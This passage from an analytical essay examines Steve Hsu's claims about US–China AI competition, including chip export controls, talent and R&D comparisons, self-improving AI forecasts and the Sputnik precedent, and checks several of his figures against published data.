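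By January 2026 his objection had changed. He told Dan Wang on Manifold that the US was spending nearly 2% of GDP on AI infrastructure, and that he doubted the spending would soon overcome China's lead in industrial robots, automated ports and car assembly. This criticism is more defensible, and Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* likewise puts the US ahead in models and software and China in AI for physical machines.

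### China's students, research budget and electricity

Hsu described China's long-run advantages in a July 2025 Spectator article, *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities*. He wrote that China has four times as many college students as the US and that each is about twice as likely to complete a technical degree, so China produces young scientists and engineers almost ten times as fast.

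Factors of four and two would give China eight times as many technical graduates as the US, but the four looks too high. China's education ministry counted about 48 million students in higher education in 2024, while the US had about 19 million, a ratio of 2.5. Multiplying that by Hsu's factor of two gives about five times as many graduates, the lower end of the range he gave in 2023.

China's advantage in numbers is smaller among people with PhDs. CSET projected in 2021 that by 2025 China would produce about 77,000 PhDs a year in science and technology, compared with 40,000 in the US. Frontier AI research probably depends more on people with this level of training than on the total number of engineers, though manufacturing needs both.

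Hsu also wrote that the US and China each spend about $1 trillion a year on research and development, measured at purchasing power parity, and that China could be spending 50% more than the US by 2030. If the two were equal in 2025, China's spending would have to grow about 8 percentage points a year faster than US spending to reach that level (1.5^(1/5) ≈ 1.084).

Official data come close to this projection. The OECD reported that research spending in 2023 grew by 8.7% in China and 1.7% in the US after inflation. If that difference lasted for five years, China would be spending about 40% more. The projection is optimistic but not absurd, and it assumes China keeps up an unusually fast pace.

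The PPP adjustment matters a great deal here, because the 3.6 trillion yuan in research spending that China's statistics bureau reported for 2024 is only about $500 billion at market exchange rates. Hsu defends PPP by arguing that salaries dominate research costs and that Chinese labs can increasingly buy equipment at home. That seems right for most fields, but PPP works badly for frontier AI, where chips are a huge expense and Chinese buyers pay world prices or more, when they can buy them at all.

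Hsu understated China's lead in electricity generation. He wrote that China produces almost twice as much as the US, but in 2024 it generated about 10 trillion kilowatt-hours to America's 4.3 trillion, or 2.3 times as much. China's electricity use grows by about 6% a year, according to *Dan Wang's 2025 annual letter* (TBPN Digest, 2026). At that rate, China adds the equivalent of about a seventh of US generation each year.

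Plentiful power partly makes up for Huawei's less efficient chips, but it can't replace chips that SMIC hasn't made. Hsu asked Li whether China had built too many data centres. Li said he couldn't tell, and that there might be too many chips for some tasks and too few for others.

Falling birth rates will eventually shrink China's advantage in people. About 18 million children were born in China in 2016 and 9 million in 2023. American births fell much less, from 3.9 million to 3.6 million, so the ratio of Chinese to American births fell from about 4.5 to 2.5. Because the children born in 2023 will not reach college age until 2041, the decline is a weak objection to Hsu's forecasts for 2030, though it is a strong objection to any claim that the advantage is permanent.

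### Where the talent goes

Immigration could offset China's numbers much sooner. Hsu told Wang that China would still have a potentially overwhelming advantage in human capital if it lost only 10% of its top people, but that losing 50% would change that. He said he didn't know which figure was closer to the truth. His evidence was anecdotal. He mentioned young Chinese researchers training models at Google, and a Californian who chose Tsinghua University in Beijing for his PhD and found it livelier than Stanford.

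Wang recalled research showing that about 90% of leading AI researchers in the US had stayed there. This is good for American labs, but Hsu wanted to know how many of China's best people go abroad in the first place. Li said that most of Z.ai's researchers had never left China to study.

### From catching up to innovating

Hsu has become more confident in what Chinese scientists can do. In 2023 he said that "catching up is easier than innovating" and left open whether China could push the frontier forward as fast as the US. In July 2025 he wrote in The Spectator that China "no longer imitates but innovates".

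R1 was part of the reason. Hsu thought its most interesting feature was that DeepSeek had taught the model to reason mainly through automated trial and error, while American labs were paying people to write out their reasoning. Huang wondered whether OpenAI had privately done the same. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it said it had trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning, which is the same general method. DeepSeek's researchers made a real contribution by working out their own version and publishing it, but they were probably not the first to make the method work.

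Li gave Hsu a more modest account of Chinese AI. He said that training a model follows standard procedures, in which a team reads the papers, runs experiments and does a lot of "dirty work" on data. He thought Z.ai had fewer people than Meta who could see where the field was going next. Li said there was "no secret sauce" when Hsu asked what Americans most misunderstood about Chinese AI.

Wang gave Hsu more support. He wanted to drop the idea that the West invents and China only scales up, pointing out that Bell Labs invented the solar panel but Chinese companies now dominate the industry. That example is better evidence that manufacturing matters than that China invents first. But Wang also thought that people may have overstated DeepSeek's success, and that American science had on the whole been better than that of authoritarian countries.

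The evidence so far fits Hsu's 2023 position better than his 2025 position. Chinese labs have stayed close to the frontier with a fraction of the compute, but they have not yet led it for any length of time.

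## The race framing and what US policy should aim for

When people say that the US and China are in an "AI race", they can mean at least four things:

- The two countries compete in AI.
- The competition has a finish line, such as superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and whoever gets there first gains a lasting advantage.
- One country's gain is the other's loss.
- The US can win by holding China back.

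These claims are separate, though people often treat one as implying the next. Coca-Cola and Pepsi, for example, have competed for more than a century without a finish line.

Hsu accepts that the two countries compete, and he calls it an AI race. (It was TP Huang who said on Manifold that he hated to think of it that way.) Hsu also rejects the idea that the US can win by holding China back. His views on the other two claims are less clear.

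In 2023 Hsu said that the US and China could have a "positive sum game" instead of the zero-sum or negative-sum one they were playing. But two years later in The Spectator he asked who would be the hegemon in Asia, a position only one country can hold. He seems to think that trade and science can benefit both sides but military dominance can't.

Commercial AI falls somewhere in between. In *State of AI, Summer 2026*, Hsu (2026) cited data showing that Chinese models accounted for most of the recent growth in usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. He thought this competition might make OpenAI worth $300 billion rather than the $1 trillion its stock market listing might imply. But American models could still be earning far more, he said, because they might cost five or ten times as much per token. If he is right about the competition, American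 labs lose revenue, but developers everywhere, including in America, get cheaper AI.

### Would a hawk want the controls?

Although Hsu wanted a positive-sum game, he argued in 2023 that the controls could be a mistake even for someone whose only goal was to crush Chinese innovation. He warned against reasoning that "I'm doing something mean to Chinese companies, so it must be good". The controls hurt Chinese companies now, but they also give Chinese toolmakers customers. As Huang pointed out, China has the engineers and money to use that opening, unlike Russia or Iran. American suppliers also lose sales that would have funded research. If these later effects are larger than the early damage, the controls will leave China stronger and America weaker.

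Hsu said only that the export controls "could be" a bad move, and the argument supports no stronger claim. It is a good reason for hawks to weigh the long-run downsides, but it doesn't establish how large they are.

Their best reply is about timing. In September 2022, weeks before the US imposed the controls on all of China, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that he wanted "as large of a lead as possible". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applied this argument to AI in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. If China couldn't get the chips, the US and its allies might have such AI to themselves for a while, and their lead might last because AI can help build better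 AI.

Amodei has a commercial interest here, since Chinese labs compete with his company. But a hawk who agrees with him can accept all of Hsu's argument about suppliers and still want export controls.

A rough calculation shows where they disagree. Suppose a lasting American advantage in AI would do ten times as much good as the controls do harm in the long run. The controls are then worth having if they have more than a 10% chance of producing that advantage. Someone who sees a 50% chance that very powerful AI arrives while the controls still hurt China, and a 40% chance that the controls would then secure a lasting lead, gets a 20% chance overall and should support them. Someone who agrees about the timing but puts the second chance at 10% gets 5% and should oppose them. So a hawk has to believe both that powerful AI is near and that the controls can turn a lead of some months into a permanent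 one.

Hsu said in his summer 2026 episode that Chinese labs have less compute partly because of sanctions and partly because American companies can raise more money. The controls therefore account for only part of the American lead.

China's controls on rare earths, the metals that go into motors and weapons, raise the same issue with the West as the target. In *Geopolitics 2026, crossover with Seeking Truth From Facts podcast*, Hsu wondered whether Beijing had used these controls too early and given the West a reason to build its own supply. But he expected the West to need many years to learn to refine the metals profitably. By that reasoning, export controls work for longer when the product is hard to replace, and Hsu agrees that EUV machines are very hard to replace. His argument is therefore much stronger against broad controls than against a narrow ban on EUV.

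### Hsu's forecast for self-improving AI

Hsu has moved closer to the hawks on timing. In his summer 2026 episode, he said significant recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design better successors, could begin within a year or two. He described a model that proposes a change to its own architecture, tests it on a small model of perhaps 8 billion parameters, and, if the test goes well, trains its successor with the change. Each generation would then be better at improving the next.

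Hsu did not say that the country that got there first would win. He thinks the main bottlenecks are training data and architecture, and that the best possible architecture might be ten or a hundred times as efficient as today's. He gave the example of extra channels that carry information past some of a network's layers. ByteDance proposed them first, but they made training unstable until DeepSeek's engineers found a way to stabilise them. Hsu thinks AI models may soon be able to make discoveries like DeepSeek's.

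If ideas can be worth a factor of a hundred, a smaller stock of chips matters less. But searching for those ideas also takes chips, and a lab with ten times as many can run ten times as many experiments. Hsu's forecast of faster progress assumes enough money, electricity and chips. DeepSeek publishes its methods while the leading American labs mostly keep theirs secret, so American labs can copy Chinese discoveries more easily than Chinese labs can copy American ones. On balance, his forecast probably makes the case for export controls stronger than it was in 2023.

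### Risk and restraint

In their reply, the hawks also assume that whoever builds superintelligence can control it, but Hsu is not confident of that. In an interview for Manifold recorded in late April 2026, he told Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI safety, that superhuman AI would probably be "a kind of alien intelligence that we won't really understand". If so, building it first could be a disaster for the winner too.

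A lead could still give the leader time to slow down. Tallinn said that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, once planned for DeepMind to get comfortably ahead, then stop and use its lead to work on safety. The plan failed because OpenAI, Anthropic and others ended up close behind. Similarly, an American lead over China doesn't give American labs time to slow down if they are racing each other.

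Hsu told Tallinn that the leading AI researchers he had recently met in Beijing and Shenzhen were "less AGI-pilled" than Americans, meaning less convinced that human-level AI is close. He also thought China could restrain its labs more easily than the US could, because people there expect the government to regulate companies. But China's leaders would first have to believe "deep down" that the danger was existential.

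This prediction about Beijing is the nearest he came in these 2026 episodes to a position on cooperation, but it isn't a proposal for Washington. He called a pause in AI development "a positive scenario", but he was questioning a guest who supports one. Tallinn, not Hsu, said that a pause needed international coordination and that China claimed to be open to it. Hsu's January 2026 geopolitics episode doesn't mention superintelligence or AI agreements. In the summer episode he discusses existential risk and *Machine God*, the documentary he is making about it. He hopes the film will reach elites who worry only about jobs and data centres. He doesn't discuss in that episode whether the US should keep its chip sanctions or seek an agreement with China.

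Hsu said in January that he had never believed in international law and that disputes ultimately come down to "pure power", which suggests he would not put much trust in a treaty alone. On that view, an AI agreement would last only as long as both governments thought it served them, though a shared fear of losing control of AI might be enough to keep them in it.

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, also questions the finish line. He thinks the two countries are pursuing different goals, with American labs focused on ever more general AI and China on using AI throughout its economy. Beijing's 2025 "AI Plus" plan fits this view, since it aims for more than 90% adoption of AI agents and devices by 2030. What Chinese researchers told Hsu also fits, although DeepSeek's founder has long said he is trying to build human-level AI.

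If Chan is right, a lag in frontier models is weaker evidence of who is winning. But this doesn't really answer Amodei, because if superintelligence arrives and gives its owner a decisive advantage, China will be affected whether or not it was trying to build it.

### Public research, defence and alliances

Hsu would rather build up American strength than hold China back. In his July 2025 Spectator article he advised the US to "revitalize public R&D, embrace AI-driven defense systems and forge alliances". This advice is general, with no budget or named programmes.

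The article explains why he wants AI in defence. In the 2025 air battle between India and Pakistan, analysts believe Pakistan's Chinese-made fighters flew with their radars off and took targeting data from the ground. Their missiles switched on their own radar only in the last moments. Hsu thinks sensor networks, along with AI inside missiles and drones, will decide future air combat. AI that has to fit inside a missile needs much less computing power than a frontier language model, which is consistent with his view that weapons don't depend on the newest chips.

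Hsu was more specific about alliances in his early 2025 conversation with Huang, where he suggested placing updated versions of the Pershing II, a Cold War missile, on Philippine and Japanese islands near Taiwan. The missiles would threaten Chinese ships and might help Taiwan negotiate a better settlement with Beijing. He thought putting them on Taiwan itself might trigger an invasion. Huang doubted that more than a few would ever leave the ground.

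Hsu also called the governments that would host these missiles "captive regimes" and said Washington might have to pressure Japan. Coercion is a weak basis for an alliance. By January 2026 he thought the Trump administration was planning for "Fortress Americas", a retreat to the western hemisphere, because it no longer expected to win a war in the western Pacific. He considered this assessment more realistic than the Biden administration's. But a US that is withdrawing from Asia will have trouble persuading Asian allies to take risks on its behalf.

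### The Sputnik comparison

Hsu's model for rebuilding American science is the US reaction to Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. He told Huang that American leaders openly called the launch humiliating and responded with a "whole of society effort". Universities built engineering departments and doctoral programmes, and even sixth-grade mathematics became more rigorous. He saw nothing similar in the US in 2025 and thought a larger Pentagon budget would fall far short of that effort.

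The reaction to Sputnik was large. Congress more than tripled the National Science Foundation's budget within a year, to $134 million, and a 1958 education act paid for student loans, graduate fellowships and better science teaching. But Hsu exaggerates when he credits Sputnik with turning backward universities into world-class ones. Universities like MIT and Berkeley were already world-class, and federal research money had been growing since the Second World War. School mathematics is his weakest example, because reformers had begun work on the "new math" before Sputnik and schools had largely abandoned it by the mid-1970s.

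The US and its allies also restricted exports of strategic technology to the Soviet bloc throughout this period. The Sputnik years are a good precedent for investing at home, but they don't show that a country has to choose between investment and export controls.

Hsu's forecasts for AI create a bigger problem for this plan. A child who entered sixth grade in 2026 will finish a first degree around 2037, about a decade after he thinks AI may start to improve itself. He also said in his summer episode that some university departments have discussed admitting fewer PhD students, because professors can get so much done with AI, and that the world may need fewer new scientists. If that happens, compute will matter more and the number of trained people will matter less. That would weaken both the case for a new Sputnik programme and his argument that China's engineers give it the long-run advantage.

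### Why he thinks Washington misjudges China

Hsu blames the lack of an American response on ignorance and on what he calls "cope", the habit of explaining away bad news. When China unveils something new, he said, Americans assume it doesn't work or China stole it. He pointed out that theft can't explain technology the US has not yet deployed. He joked that leaders would dismiss even a Chinese moon base as useless, probably fake and probably stolen. He said there are now "literally no technical people on Capitol Hill", whereas during the Cold War, as he remembers it, politicians asked physicists what would happen and got accurate answers.

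That last claim is false. Bill Foster, a congressman from Illinois, is a particle physicist. He is also an awkward example for Hsu, because he shows that someone can understand the technology and still want tighter controls. In 2025 he backed legislation to track exported AI chips so that smugglers could not get them to China.

Hsu is more convincing about the habit of dismissing Chinese progress, which the surprise over R1 illustrated. But technical knowledge doesn't guarantee good forecasts either. He and Huang underestimated how many AI chips China would need.

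### Mobilising without a zero-sum rivalry

Hsu's call for national mobilisation is mostly compatible with his wish for a positive-sum game when it comes to research and education, despite the apparent conflict. Better mathematics teaching in Ohio doesn't harm China, and scientists in both countries can use published results.

Defence is harder to reconcile, because missiles that protect Taiwan also threaten Chinese ships, and Beijing can respond by building more of its own. Political support is another difficulty. Sputnik moved Congress because it frightened and humiliated Americans, and it is hard to see what else would produce an effort on that scale. But fear also distorts judgement. After Sputnik, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but by 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the US was well ahead.

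The Cold War suggests that mobilisation and restraint can coexist. In 1963, less than six years after Sputnik, the US, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were harder to detect from abroad, because they could not agree on inspections. AI training would probably be more like the underground tests, because, as Hsu told Tallinn, it is "not easy to audit the compute" inside a data centre.
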